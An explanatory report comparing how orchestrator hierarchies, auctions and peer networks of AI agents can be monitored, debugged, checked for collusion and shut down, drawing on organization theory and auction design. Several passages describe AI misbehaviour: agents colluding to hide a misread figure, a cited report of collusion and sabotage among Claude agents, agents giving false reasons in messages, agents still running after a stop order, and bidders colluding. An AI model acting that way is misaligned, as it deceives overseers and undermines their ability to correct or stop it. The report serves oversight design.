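# Oversight of AI agent teams: orchestrator hierarchies, auctions and peer networks compared

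## What are the three ways of organizing AI agents, and what must an overseer be able to do?

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. Its tools might include a web browser, a file editor or a program that runs code. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent uses the result of each action to choose the next, until it finishes or something stops it. Developers sometimes put several agents on one job. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, recommends doing so in three situations: when irrelevant material would clutter a single agent's working memory, when parts of the job can run at the same time, and when different parts need different tools or instructions.

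There are three basic ways to organize such a group. In an orchestrator hierarchy, one agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, and combines the results they report back. A hierarchy can have several layers, with assignments passed down and results passed up. In an auction, agents bid for tasks, and a fixed rule determines the winner and the payment. In a peer network, agents of equal standing coordinate by sending each other messages or by working in a shared space.

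The overseer is the person, organization or separate monitoring program responsible for what the agents do. An overseer has to monitor the agents, find out which one caused a failure, detect collusion between them and, if necessary, shut the whole system down. The structure affects all four jobs because it determines where information collects and how many agents a single instruction can reach. Researchers have compared hierarchies and peer groups directly, but those experiments rarely include auctions, so conclusions about auctions rest on less evidence.

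The topology of a system is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. A trace is the recorded sequence of a system's inputs, messages, actions and results. Alenezi (2026), in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, argues that a detailed trace should include the prompts, tool calls, responses, delays and errors at each step, and that nobody can engineer agent systems reliably without one.

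### A merger report with one wrong figure

Suppose a company is thinking of buying a smaller rival and asks five agents for a report. One reads the rival's accounts, another reads its contracts and lawsuits, and a third studies the market. The fourth estimates what the rival is worth, and the fifth compiles the report. The accounts agent misreads a chart and puts the rival's debt at $105 million instead of $10.5 million. The valuation agent correctly subtracts debt from the value of the business, but because the debt figure is wrong, its estimate is $94.5 million too low, and the report advises against a deal that was worth making.

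*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional but plausible error. A forecasting agent that handles difficult market analysis well misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K", and a purchasing agent promptly orders materials for 105,000 units. Reid and colleagues use the example to argue that an agent's abilities are uneven in ways people do not expect, and that the next agent typically accepts a bad number without the sanity check a human colleague might make.

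The same five agents can take any of the three forms:

| Structure | Role of the fifth agent | Links | How the wrong debt figure reaches the valuation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator hierarchy | Orchestrator over four subagents | 4 | Up to the orchestrator, then down |
| Auction | Auctioneer facing four bidders | 4 | Through the auctioneer, along with the valuation task |
| Peer network | A peer that drafts the report | 10 | Directly, or through any other peer |

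The peer network has 10 links because every pair of agents has one, and *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Fifty agents would have 1,225 links in a peer network, compared with 49 in a tree. The hierarchy and the auction look the same when drawn, as a hub with four spokes, although they work differently.

### One work cycle under an orchestrator

Magentic-One, which Microsoft researchers released in 2024, is a good example of how a hierarchy works internally. Its test scores come from an earlier generation of models, but its design is still instructive. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an orchestrator with four subagents: one operates a web browser, one reads files, one writes programs and one runs them. The orchestrator keeps two sets of structured notes, the task ledger and the progress ledger.

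The orchestrator first fills in the task ledger, listing given or verified facts, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. For the merger report, the rival's debt would be a fact to look up, and the rival's value would be a fact to work out. The orchestrator then reads a short description of each subagent and writes a plan in ordinary language, assigning steps to particular agents. The plan is a loose guide that nobody has to follow exactly.

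At each step of the work, the orchestrator fills in the progress ledger by answering five questions: whether the request is fully satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should go next, and what that agent should do. The chosen agent acts and reports back, and the orchestrator answers the questions again.

The orchestrator also counts stalls, adding one whenever it detects a loop or a lack of progress. In the Microsoft experiments, once the count passed two, the orchestrator stopped, analyzed what had gone wrong, updated the task ledger and wrote a new plan. Every agent then had to clear its memory and start again. The run ends when the orchestrator judges the task complete or the system reaches a limit on time or attempts. The orchestrator then reviews the full transcript and gives its answer or best guess, which the system returns with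 a trace.

When Fourney and colleagues tried a simpler orchestrator that only chose which agent would speak next, with no ledgers, plan or loop detection, performance on a set of general-assistant questions fell by 31%.

But the misread debt can still enter the task ledger as a fact. When the accounts agent reports $105 million, a step is complete and the team is moving forward, so the stall count stays at zero. None of the five questions concerns the accuracy of a figure, so the orchestrator would catch the error only if it happened to notice a conflict with other information. If a later stall forces a new plan, the chart is cleared from the accounts agent's memory while the figure stays in the ledger, and only the trace would still connect the figure to the chart.

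Some newer ledgers make responsibility more explicit. The system in *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), built for mathematical research, gives every task an identifier, a description, an owner and a status, and automated checks ensure that every pending task has an owner. An overseer can then see who was responsible for each task, but not whether they did it correctly.

### One work cycle among peers

Peers can coordinate by debating. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes the best-known version, by Du and colleagues. Several agents propose answers independently, then look for weaknesses in each other's reasoning. In a typical round, each agent reads and criticizes what the others wrote, then revises its own answer. After a few rounds, the system needs a rule for turning several answers into one, such as a vote.

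Debate can check an answer when several agents have done the same work. In the merger example, the agents divided the work, so only one has looked at the chart and the others have no reading of their own to compare with its figure. If all five had read the rival's accounts, a debate would have a good chance of exposing the misread figure, because four agents would answer $10.5 million and one would answer $105 million. Repeating the work takes much more computation, though, and the agent that disagrees with the rest may be right.

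The other common arrangement is a shared workspace, such as a database or a set of files. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes how this works. Someone puts a question or dataset into the workspace. Each agent checks the workspace for anything relevant, acts on what it finds and writes its findings back. There is no coordinator. In the merger example, the accounts agent writes down the debt and the valuation agent finds it there a few minutes later.

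Stopping is harder here than in Magentic-One because no agent counts stalls. Agents can comment on each other's findings and answer those comments indefinitely while the bill grows. Designers therefore have to build in a stopping rule: a time limit, a set number of cycles without new findings, or an agent that decides when the workspace contains a good enough answer. Such an agent has a little of an orchestrator's authority, so a group of nominally equal agents may still have some hierarchy.

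An auction has a shorter cycle. The auctioneer announces a task, agents submit bids, and the bidding rule determines the winner, who does the work and delivers it. For the merger report, the four specialists might bid to analyse the accounts, each offering a price or an estimate of how well it would do. Alenezi lists bidding among the standard ways to coordinate agents, alongside orchestrators and debate. Whether an agent gains by exaggerating its abilities depends on the details of the bidding rule.

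### Who decides, who sees what and who owns the agents

Two systems can both be organized as trees but differ in whether a model or a script decides the next step. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model can decide turn by turn what to assign to subagents, according to its documentation. In what Anthropic calls a dynamic workflow, Claude first writes a script that launches the subagents and sets the order of steps and the conditions for repeating them. A user can read this script before approving the run and compare it with the script from an earlier run. When Claude assigns work turn by turn, the user can't review its decisions in advance because it hasn't made them yet.

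They can also differ in what information each agent receives. Magentic-One's orchestrator takes the conversation so far into account at every step. A Claude Code subagent works in a separate memory and returns only a condensed version of its findings. A workflow passes on even less, because intermediate results stay inside the script and Claude receives the final answer. Even Magentic-One's orchestrator, according to *AgentX* (2025), has only descriptions of the other agents, and an agent passes on its reflections about what a tool returned rather than everything in its memory. An orchestrator preparing the merger report might therefore read "debt: $105 million" and never see the chart. Reid and colleagues point out that subagents, for their part, generally cannot see the full task.

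Oversight also depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues confine their guidance to agents under a single organization, which controls how all of them are set up and deployed. They contrast these with agents that different parties deploy, which may have no common oversight and may pursue conflicting aims. If the accounts agent belonged to the rival's own accountants, the diagram would stay the same, but the buyer could no longer inspect that agent's trace or switch it off, and could only stop using its output. The accountants might also have reasons to prefer one debt figure over another.

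### The overseer's four jobs

An overseer must be able to examine and stop the orchestrator as well as the other agents. Both the overseer and the orchestrator monitor the other agents, but the orchestrator does so to finish the task. The orchestrator is itself an agent that can make the decisive mistake, and it may share its subagents' weaknesses. In Magentic-One's default set-up, for example, the same model powers the orchestrator and every subagent that uses a model.

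*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that separated coordination from oversight. A lead agent and 999 helpers worked on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The lead's job was to split up the problem and assign the parts. A separate classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

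Monitoring means following the agents' work closely enough to notice trouble while there is still time to act. In the merger example, a successful overseer would flag the debt figure before the report reaches the board. An overseer that questioned every figure would also catch this one, but people soon stop reading such alarms, so an overseer must also keep false alarms rare.

Failure attribution means identifying, after a run fails, which agent and which step were responsible. That step is the decisive error, the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. In this example, the accounts agent made the decisive error when it read the chart. The valuation agent produced the wrong price, but its arithmetic was correct, so an overseer who changed that agent would see the same failure again. Qi and colleagues warn that attributing failures by hand becomes impractical as runs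 grow longer and agents depend more on one another.

Collusion is coordination among some agents that serves them or a side goal at the expense of the task or the people they work for. Misreading a chart is an honest mistake, but it would be collusion if the accounts agent later spotted the error and the valuation agent agreed to keep quiet so that neither had to redo its work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, sabotage and coordination failures in experiments with groups of Claude agents. Agents in a team are supposed to coordinate, so an overseer must be able to find the secret agreement and identify the agents that took part, without interfering with ordinary teamwork.

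Shutdown means stopping all the agents in a system and withdrawing their ability to act. Agents can keep running after the order is given. When a user stops a workflow in Claude Code, the run stays on the screen while any agent's process is still active, and a second stop command sends those processes the signal again. The program also refuses to relaunch the workflow until the old agents have exited, so that two copies cannot run at once. A shutdown succeeds if, within a known time, no agent is running, no waiting task can start one again, and no agent has a working password or access key. It cannot undo everything the agents have already done, such as emailing the draft to the board.

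### What developers recommend and use in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic compared five patterns for coordinating agents. The last column below relates each of them to the three structures.

| Pattern | How it works | Main weakness, according to Anthropic | Nearest structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator-verifier | One agent produces work; another accepts it or returns it with feedback | A verifier without clear criteria approves everything | A checking loop that fits inside any structure |
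| Orchestrator-subagent | A lead agent hands out short, well-defined tasks and combines the results | Details disappear as they pass through the lead | Hierarchy |
| Agent teams | A coordinator starts long-lived workers, which claim tasks from a shared queue | Workers cannot easily share findings and may make conflicting changes | Hierarchy with looser control |
| Message bus | Agents publish events, and a router delivers them to agents that subscribe | Chains of events are hard to trace, and a router can fail silently | Mixed |
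| Shared state | Agents read and write a common store with no coordinator | Agents duplicate work or react to each other endlessly | Peer network |

None of the five is an auction. For most purposes, Anthropic advises starting with orchestrator-subagent, which it says handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination overhead. This is one company's advice about getting work done, and it doesn't establish which structure is easiest to oversee. Anthropic also advises many customers not to build a team of agents at all. Its multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process and customers pay for) as a single agent on an equivalent task, and it has seen development teams spend months on elaborate designs only to find that better instructions for one agent worked equally well.

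Anthropic's own product also favors hierarchy. In Claude Code, subagents report to the conversation that launched them. Agent teams, whose members share a task list and message each other directly, are still experimental and off by default. Anthropic's August research suggests a reason for the caution: agents cooperate efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear response, but struggle with long-lived peers and no clear hierarchy.

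Hierarchies can already be very large. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how the programmer Jarred Sumner used workflows to translate Bun, software for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. A script controlled a tree of hundreds of agents working in parallel, and every file went through a generator-verifier loop with two reviewers. The result, about 750,000 lines of code, was merged eleven days after the first change.

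Such mixtures are common. Anthropic notes that production systems often combine patterns, for instance an orchestrator for the overall job and a shared workspace for the part that needs close collaboration. Qi and colleagues class six of the 12 research frameworks they compare as hybrid, three as centralized and three as distributed, but they chose the 12 to illustrate different designs, so the counts are weak evidence of what companies run. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a 28.7-hour run with 1,000 agents, was also a mixture. The developers imposed only a hierarchy, but they also provided a shared database, which the agents used to claim tasks, swap notes and log finished work.

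## What does organization theory predict about hierarchies, markets and flat groups?

Economists and management researchers have compared hierarchies, markets and groups of equals since the 1930s. Some of their theories are about information, namely how many messages a structure needs and how many mistakes get past its checks. Others are about motives, such as the temptation to shirk or take a bribe. The theories about information apply more reliably to AI agents, because messages use resources and checks miss errors regardless of the agents' goals. The theories about motives apply only where an agent or its owner has something to gain.

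### Why firms replace markets

Prices can coordinate work without anybody in charge, yet much work happens inside firms, where people change departments because a manager tells them to. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that this is because using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of those contracts with one, in which a worker agrees to follow a manager's directions within certain limits. This is especially useful when buyers know they will need help but can't yet say what kind.

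With the five agents preparing the merger report, the company might buy a summary of the rival's accounts at auction. If the summary mentions a suspicious loan, the company needs a second auction to find an agent to investigate it. An orchestrator would instead send the accounts agent a new instruction.

Coase also explained why the whole economy isn't one big firm. As a firm grows, each extra transaction becomes harder to organize, and managers make more mistakes in allocating people and materials. A firm therefore tends to grow until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as using the market. An invention like the telephone lowers the cost of both, so it can make firms larger or smaller, depending on which cost falls more. Cheap, fast messages between AI agents could likewise favor either larger hierarchies or more use of markets.

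Oliver Williamson, who built on this work from the 1970s, argued in *The Economics of Organization* (1981) that markets work badly when a supplier has made an investment that is valuable only to one buyer. Many agents might bid to read the rival's accounts, but once the winner has spent days on them, the losing bidders are no longer real alternatives. Competition protects the buyer less as the agent learns more, so the agent's owner can raise the price or let it do less careful work. A company that owns the agent can avoid much of this problem by saving the agent's memory and loading it into a replacement, but a company that rents the agent usually can't.

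### Measuring each member's share of joint work

When two people lift heavy cargo into a truck, the weight of the cargo doesn't show how hard each person lifted. Alchian and Demsetz (1972) used this example in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* to explain why teams have bosses. Each lifter can slack off and bear only part of the loss, so the team does better if one person specializes in watching the others, estimating what each contributes ("metering") and replacing those who contribute too little. To give the monitor a reason to work hard too, Alchian and Demsetz proposed that the monitor keep whatever is left after paying everyone else.

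An orchestrator fills only part of that role. It reads its subagents' reports and chooses which subagent to use next. But it keeps no profit, so its position at the top of the tree doesn't make it careful, though its training may.

Alchian and Demsetz disagreed with Coase about authority. They thought that an employer has no more power over a worker than a customer has over a grocer, since either can only take the business elsewhere. This is doubtful for employment and even less accurate for AI agents, because an agent's owner has powers over it that a customer does not have over a grocer.

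Could a team manage without a monitor if it divided its earnings cleverly enough? Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that it could not, provided that the members can observe only their joint output and share out exactly that output. Suppose member *i* chooses an effort *a*ᵢ that nobody else can see, at a personal cost *v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ). Together the members produce an output worth *x*, and member *i* receives *s*ᵢ(*x*). When the payments change smoothly with output, the proof takes three steps:

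1. For the team as a whole, member *i* should keep working until a little more effort costs as much as it adds to output: ∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′.
2. A self-interested member stops when that effort costs as much as it adds to the member's own pay: *s*ᵢ′ × ∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′.
3. The two conditions agree only if *s*ᵢ′ = 1, so every member would have to gain a full dollar whenever output rose by a dollar. But the payments add up to *x*, so together they can rise by only one dollar.

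When five members share output equally, each gains 20 cents from adding a dollar of value, so all five do too little. Holmström's remedy was to add an outsider who does none of the work. The members share the output if it reaches the efficient level. Otherwise the outsider keeps everything, so a member who slacks loses their entire payment. Eswaran and Kotwal pointed out in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (1984) that the outsider profits when the team fails, and could secretly pay one member to make sure that it does.

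Developers who train a team of agents can avoid Holmström's result, because a training reward is a number they don't have to divide. They can credit each of five agents with the full value of the report, so that every agent's reward rises and falls with the team's success, as efficiency requires. But the shared score doesn't show which agents helped, and an agent that misread a chart gets full marks if the report succeeds anyway. Holmström's result applies again when agents with different owners split a fixed fee.

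Ouchi (1980) argued in *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* that the best form of control depends on how hard it is to judge performance and how far people's goals conflict. Markets can work when goals conflict, as long as people can price each contribution accurately. Bureaucracies, which rely on rules and supervisors, suit cases where performance is harder to judge and goals partly conflict. When performance is very hard to judge, Ouchi favored the clan, a group whose members have absorbed the same values and so want much the same thing.

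A peer network resembles a clan only if its agents share the overseer's goals. Copies of one model share the same training, which is a little like a common upbringing. But an overseer can't observe a model's goals directly, and any flaw in the training would affect every copy. On Ouchi's account, then, a flat group is a good choice if the overseer already has reason to trust the agents, but not if the overseer is still trying to find out whether to trust them.

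### Counting messages and breakdowns

Other researchers set motives aside and counted. Malone (1986), in *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure*, treated an organization as a set of tasks, workers to perform them and managers to assign them. The model appeared in a journal the next year, in Malone's *Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets* (1987). It compares four structures:

- A product hierarchy gives each project its own manager and its own specialists.
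- A functional hierarchy pools specialists of the same type under a manager, who answers to an executive office.
- A centralized market has a broker who keeps track of the suppliers and matches clients to them.
- A decentralized market has no broker, so each client asks every supplier for a bid.

An auctioneer resembles the broker, and an orchestrator whose managers each direct a pool of similar subagents resembles the functional hierarchy. None of the four structures is a group of equals. The decentralized market comes closest, since anyone who needs help can contact anyone who might provide it.

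Malone compared three costs. Production costs cover the workers' capacity and the delay before they finish a task. Coordination costs depend on the number of communication links and messages. Vulnerability costs are the losses when a worker or manager fails. With ten projects and ten workers of one type, the assumptions give these results:

| Structure | Links | Messages per task | Production cost | Vulnerability cost |
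|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product hierarchy | 10 | 2 | High | Above the decentralized market |
| Functional hierarchy | 11 | 4 | Low | Above both markets |
| Centralized market | 20 | 4 | Low | Above the decentralized market |
| Decentralized market | 100 | 22 | Low | Lowest |

Production costs depend on whether projects share specialists. In a product hierarchy they don't, so one project's specialist may sit idle while another's has a long queue. The other three structures can send the next task to whichever specialist is free.

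In a product hierarchy, a single task takes two messages, one from the manager assigning the work and one from the specialist reporting back. A broker or functional manager adds a step in each direction, for a total of four. In a decentralized market, the client sends ten requests, receives ten bids, notifies the winner and receives a report when the work is done, for a total of 22. The decentralized market's coordination costs also grow fastest with size, because every client needs a link to every supplier. Contacting fewer suppliers lowers these costs, but Malone showed that the decentralized market still has the highest coordination costs if there are more than two clients and each contacts at least two suppliers.

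Vulnerability depends on whether the part that fails has a substitute. If a supplier in a decentralized market fails, the client gives the task to another. If a product hierarchy's specialist fails, that project stops. If a broker or functional manager fails, every project stops, and the functional hierarchy also has an executive office that can fail. The model can't show whether a product hierarchy is more vulnerable than a functional one, because that depends on how often managers fail compared with workers, and how much harm each failure does.

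In *Modeling the Performance of Organizational Structures*, Malone and Smith (1988) used mainly queueing theory to rank the same four structures on the same three costs, for both computer systems and human organizations. Niman (1992), in a note on *Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets*, argued that the definition of vulnerability should include the opportunities an organization misses when its structure keeps it from adjusting to changes in the market. When Malone added the fixed cost of keeping a manager or broker, several of the comparisons between structures became indeterminate.

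The fully centralized hierarchy, which Malone found to be rare among people, is the most relevant structure for AI agents. A single manager decides both what needs doing and who should do it. Production costs are low because the workers are pooled, and each task needs only two messages, as in the product hierarchy. But everything stops when the manager fails, and one person can't make so many decisions. Malone speculated that information technology might raise that limit and make the structure more common. A single orchestrator that plans a job and assigns every step, as in Magentic-One, is very close to this kind of hierarchy.

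The limit still applies to AI agents. *Managing the Machine*, by Tambe, Gao and colleagues, quotes a warning from LangGraph, a toolkit for building agent systems, that adding agents can "overwhelm a single supervisor". LangGraph's recommended solution is to form specialized teams within a larger hierarchy, as growing human organizations have done.

Two of the model's assumptions are too optimistic for agents. One is that workers fail independently, so a second supplier is a real substitute for the first. If both suppliers are copies of the same AI model, the second may misread the same chart in the same way. The other is that somebody notices when a worker fails. A misread debt figure looks like finished work, so nobody reassigns the task. Both problems weaken the main advantage of a decentralized market, which is the ease of replacing a failed worker.

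### One approval or two

Companies that worry about unsafe actions often add a second reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, analyzed how this affects errors. In their model, an organization chooses among good and bad projects, and its reviewers sometimes misjudge them. They call the organization a hierarchy if a project needs approval from every reviewer in the chain, and a polyarchy if approval from any one reviewer is enough.

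Suppose two reviewers each wrongly pass 10% of unsafe actions and wrongly block 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If both must approve, an unsafe action gets through only when both are wrong, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. A safe action gets through only when both are right, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the pair blocks 19% of safe actions. If one approval is enough, the pair passes 19% of unsafe actions and blocks 1% of safe ones.

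Reviewers that run on the same model are unlikely to err independently. Let *q* be the error rate of each of two reviewers and *ρ* the correlation between their errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the reviewers always err together. The chance that both are wrong is *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*). With an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

| Rule | Unsafe actions that pass | Safe actions that the rule blocks |
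|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Both must approve, independent errors | 1% | 19% |
| Both must approve, correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Either may approve, independent errors | 19% | 1% |
| Either may approve, correlation 0.5 | 14.5% | 5.5% |

An overseer who expects 1% of unsafe actions to pass when 5.5% do would underestimate the danger more than fivefold. The 0.5 is only an illustration, so overseers need to measure the figure for their own reviewers. They can try to lower it by using different models, or by giving the second reviewer evidence the first hasn't seen. In the merger example, a second reviewer that looks at the original chart is much more useful than one that rereads the accounts agent's summary.

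Whether the second approval is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe actions are and how much damage they do. If one action in 1,000 is unsafe, requiring both approvals is worthwhile only when letting an unsafe action through does more than 999 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Sending a confidential file to the rival might be that harmful, but a clumsy sentence in the report would not be. With equal error rates like these, correlation doesn't change the threshold because it reduces the benefit and the harm of adding the second reviewer by the same proportion.

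Agents arranged in a tree form a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense only if an action needs a second approval before it is carried out. An orchestrator that learns of a subagent's email after it was sent has not approved it. In Anthropic's Fermat experiment, a classifier separate from the lead agent provided a second approval by checking each command before it ran. Peer networks easily become polyarchies, because an agent that is refused by one peer can ask another. If approval from any one of five independent reviewers is enough, and each passes 10% of unsafe actions, 41% of unsafe actions get through.

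### When the supervisor takes a bribe

Reviewers can also mislead on purpose. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1986) studied an organization with a principal, a supervisor and a worker. In a simplified version of the model, the worker knows whether a job is easy, but the principal doesn't. The worker can pretend that an easy job is hard and collect the higher pay. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job is easy, and can hide this proof but not forge it.

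Suppose the pretense is worth $20,000 to the worker. The worker would pay the supervisor up to that amount to keep quiet, so the principal must offer at least $20,000 for the proof. If *G* is the worker's gain and *R* is the supervisor's reward for reporting, the principal prevents the deal by setting *R* ≥ *G*. But secret payments are often awkward, so in later versions of the model, each dollar the worker gives up is worth only *k* dollars to the supervisor, with *k* between 0 and 1. The condition then becomes *R* ≥ *kG*. At *k* = 0.5, a reward of $10,000 is enough.

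An overseer can therefore discourage collusion without raising the reward, by reducing what the worker stands to gain or by making side deals harder to strike. Adding witnesses also helps. If four peers hold the proof and each would receive *R* for reporting it, the worker has to bribe all four, so any reward above $5,000 makes the bribes cost more than a secret worth $20,000. This is an argument for letting several agents see each other's work. The argument fails if the four are copies of one model and all respond to an offer in the same way, or if they will accept a favor that is easier to give than money, such as approving one another's mistakes.

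Tirole assumes that nobody can forge proof, but a language model can easily write a convincing false accusation, and a generous reward would encourage it to do so. An overseer should therefore reward only reports that it can check against the trace.

### Where agents differ from employees

Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) argue that the experience of successful human organizations can inform the design of agent systems, because those organizations have had to balance reliability against limited resources, as designers of agent systems do now. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues make a stronger claim in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. They favor systems of agents with deliberately limited abilities and permissions, because people have long experience of regulating markets and other systems with many participants, and much less experience of steering a single large AI model.

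They acknowledge that such systems inherit familiar problems, including collusion, fake identities and regulators that come to serve the industries they regulate. They also warn that an orchestrator with unrestricted access to every tool and all the information would recreate the single powerful model one level up. They suggest, among other things, giving orchestrators narrow mandates and having several independent orchestrators check one another. This is a position paper, so it relies on argument and analogy.

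Agents differ from employees in ways that weaken several of the older theories. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, note that people can roll agents back, replay them and fork them. An overseer can restart the merger team from a saved point with a different accounts agent and see whether the valuation changes, whereas a foreman can't have two lifters load the same truck again with one of them replaced. Holmström's premise that people can observe only the joint output therefore no longer holds. But because an agent may answer differently each time, the overseer would need several replays to be confident that the replacement caused the change, and replays can't recall an email that has already been sent.

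The same ease of copying makes it harder to get an independent second opinion. Lattimer and colleagues point to research showing that agents built on the same model, or on closely related ones, often go wrong in the same places. Five such agents therefore provide fewer independent opinions than five people would. Agents also tend to agree with what they are told, even when it is wrong, so a reviewer that sees another agent's approval before deciding is less useful than one that decides first.

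An overseer can also read everything that agents write to each other, provided the system records it, whereas few employers know everything their staff say to each other. This reduces the need for Tirole's supervisor, since the principal can look at the evidence directly. But a thousand agents write far more than a person can read, so the overseer will probably delegate the reading to another AI model, which becomes a new supervisor with its own weaknesses. Agents may also leave the reasons for an action out of their messages or give false ones.

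Motives are the hardest thing to compare between people and AI agents. An agent has no rent to pay, and promising it $20,000 may have no effect. Lattimer and colleagues say that agents don't have the same incentives and motivations as humans. Incentive theory is still relevant, because training rewards some behaviors over others, and an agent may pursue a high score, an early finish or approval from a checker. But nobody can assume in advance which of these a particular model will pursue, or how strongly. The theory applies more reliably when agents have different owners, because the owners do care about money and can instruct their agents accordingly.

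### Trying management ideas on agents

The alternative to arguing about the analogy is to test it. In December 2026 Lattimer and colleagues, at Northeastern University and Stanford University, proposed a field called Agent Management Science, the study of how to organize and oversee agents. They took hypotheses from research on human organizations and tried them on AI agents, looking in particular at three ideas:

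- Groupthink is a group's tendency to settle on one view too early.
- Contingency theory is the claim that the best structure depends on the task.
- Superstitious learning happens when people credit a success to something that didn't cause it.

They report that all three apply to agents.

Their main experiment ran OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. They wanted to avoid what they call idea basins, in which a system gets stuck in one line of reasoning. Their prover explores alternatives and then has a team check each promising answer.

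| Organization | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% |
| Team of four | 57% |
| Organization that works in phases | 78% |

The model was the same throughout, so the way the agents worked together more than doubled the success rate. But the sample was only 23 problems. The percentages correspond to about 8, 13 and 18 problems solved, so the phased organization beat the team of four by about five. The design fits Sah and Stiglitz's theory quite well. Exploration lets many ideas go forward, as in a polyarchy, and checking then makes acceptance harder, as in a hierarchy.

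A second experiment bears more directly on the choice of structure. Lattimer and colleagues had ten agents work on a test called ProgramLab, either as one group or as separate teams. Choosing the better structure raised performance by up to 13 points, but which one was better depended on the task, as contingency theory predicts. Both experiments measured how well the agents did the work, but an overseer might prefer a lower-scoring structure if its errors were easier to find.

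Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, doubts that people will need to design these organizations for much longer. Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that getting agents to work as a group would take careful construction, like building a company, but wrote in October that this was a mistake and that AI can learn to organize work too. The ArXivMath results suggest that deliberate design still helped on very hard problems two months later, although future models may find such arrangements themselves. If they do, a team could also change its structure during a run, and an overseer who relied on two approvals for every payment would have to check that the team still required both.

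## How does an auction among agents work, and what oversight does it provide?

An orchestrator assigns tasks using what it knows about its subagents. In an auction, the agents supply this information through bids, and a fixed rule uses the bids to assign the tasks. This helps an overseer because the bids and the rule together explain why a particular agent got the job, though inaccurate bids make the explanation less reliable.

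### The contract net

Programs were bidding for work decades before language models existed. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described how computers and sensors spread over a large area could share out work without a central controller. The computer that has a task to give away is the manager of that task, and the one that takes it on is the contractor. They exchange four main messages:

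1. **Announcement:** The manager describes the task briefly and states who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes.
2. **Bid:** Eligible computers that are free describe what they can offer.
3. **Award:** The manager ranks the bids and picks a contractor.
4. **Report:** The contractor sends back its results, in stages or all at once.

In Smith's example, the network is mapping vehicle traffic. Computer 25 has plenty of processing power but no sensors, so it announces a signal-gathering task, open only to machines in its area that have a sensor. Computer 42 bids, giving its position and listing three sensors. Computer 25 then awards it a contract to supply data from two of them.

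The agents don't exchange money, and the manager ranks bids by whatever criteria suit the task, such as location. Vidal, in *Contract Net Task Allocation*, notes that the standard protocol doesn't specify how much an agent should bid, and suggests bidding its marginal cost, the extra work of adding the new task to those it already has. An agent that has already read the rival's accounts to find its revenue could find its debt with little extra work, so it would bid low.

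The manager stays responsible for the task after awarding it. It monitors the work and can announce the task again if the contractor fails. A contractor can also split its task and auction off the parts, which makes it a manager too. This creates a tree, as in an orchestrator hierarchy, but the tree grows during the work and each contractor chooses its own subcontractors, so an overseer can't know its shape in advance.

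### Paying the second-lowest price

Prices give bidders a reason to be dishonest. Suppose reading the rival's accounts would cost three agents 4, 6 and 9. If the auctioneer pays the winner its own bid, the agent with the lowest cost makes no profit by bidding 4, so it will try to bid just below what it expects the others to bid. If it guesses too high and bids 7, the job goes to the agent whose cost is 6.

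Under the second-price rule, the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid, so agents don't need to guess each other's bids. If all three agents bid their true costs, the one whose cost is 4 wins, receives 6 and makes a profit of 2. No other bid would earn it more, because any bid below 6 brings the same payment and any bid above 6 loses the job. The agent whose cost is 6 has no reason to lie either, because it would have to bid below 4 to win and would then receive 4 for work that costs it 6.

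*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) gives a short general proof for a related auction. In the simplest version, *c* is an agent's cost and *m* is the lowest bid from anyone else, so winning is worth *m* − *c*:

- If *c* is below *m*, winning is profitable, and a bid of *c* wins.
- If *c* is above *m*, winning would lose money, and a bid of *c* loses.

An agent's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid, so its best strategy is to bid its true cost, whatever the others do. The auctioneer pays 6 for work that costs the agent 4, in effect paying an extra 2 to get an honest bid.

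The argument assumes that each agent acts alone. If the agent with a cost of 6 agrees to bid 9, the winner receives 9 and can share the extra 3. A later section discusses this form of collusion. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) add in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that the guarantee covers only agents whose goals are limited to the current transaction. An agent that expects to meet the same rivals again might accept a loss now to drive one of them out.

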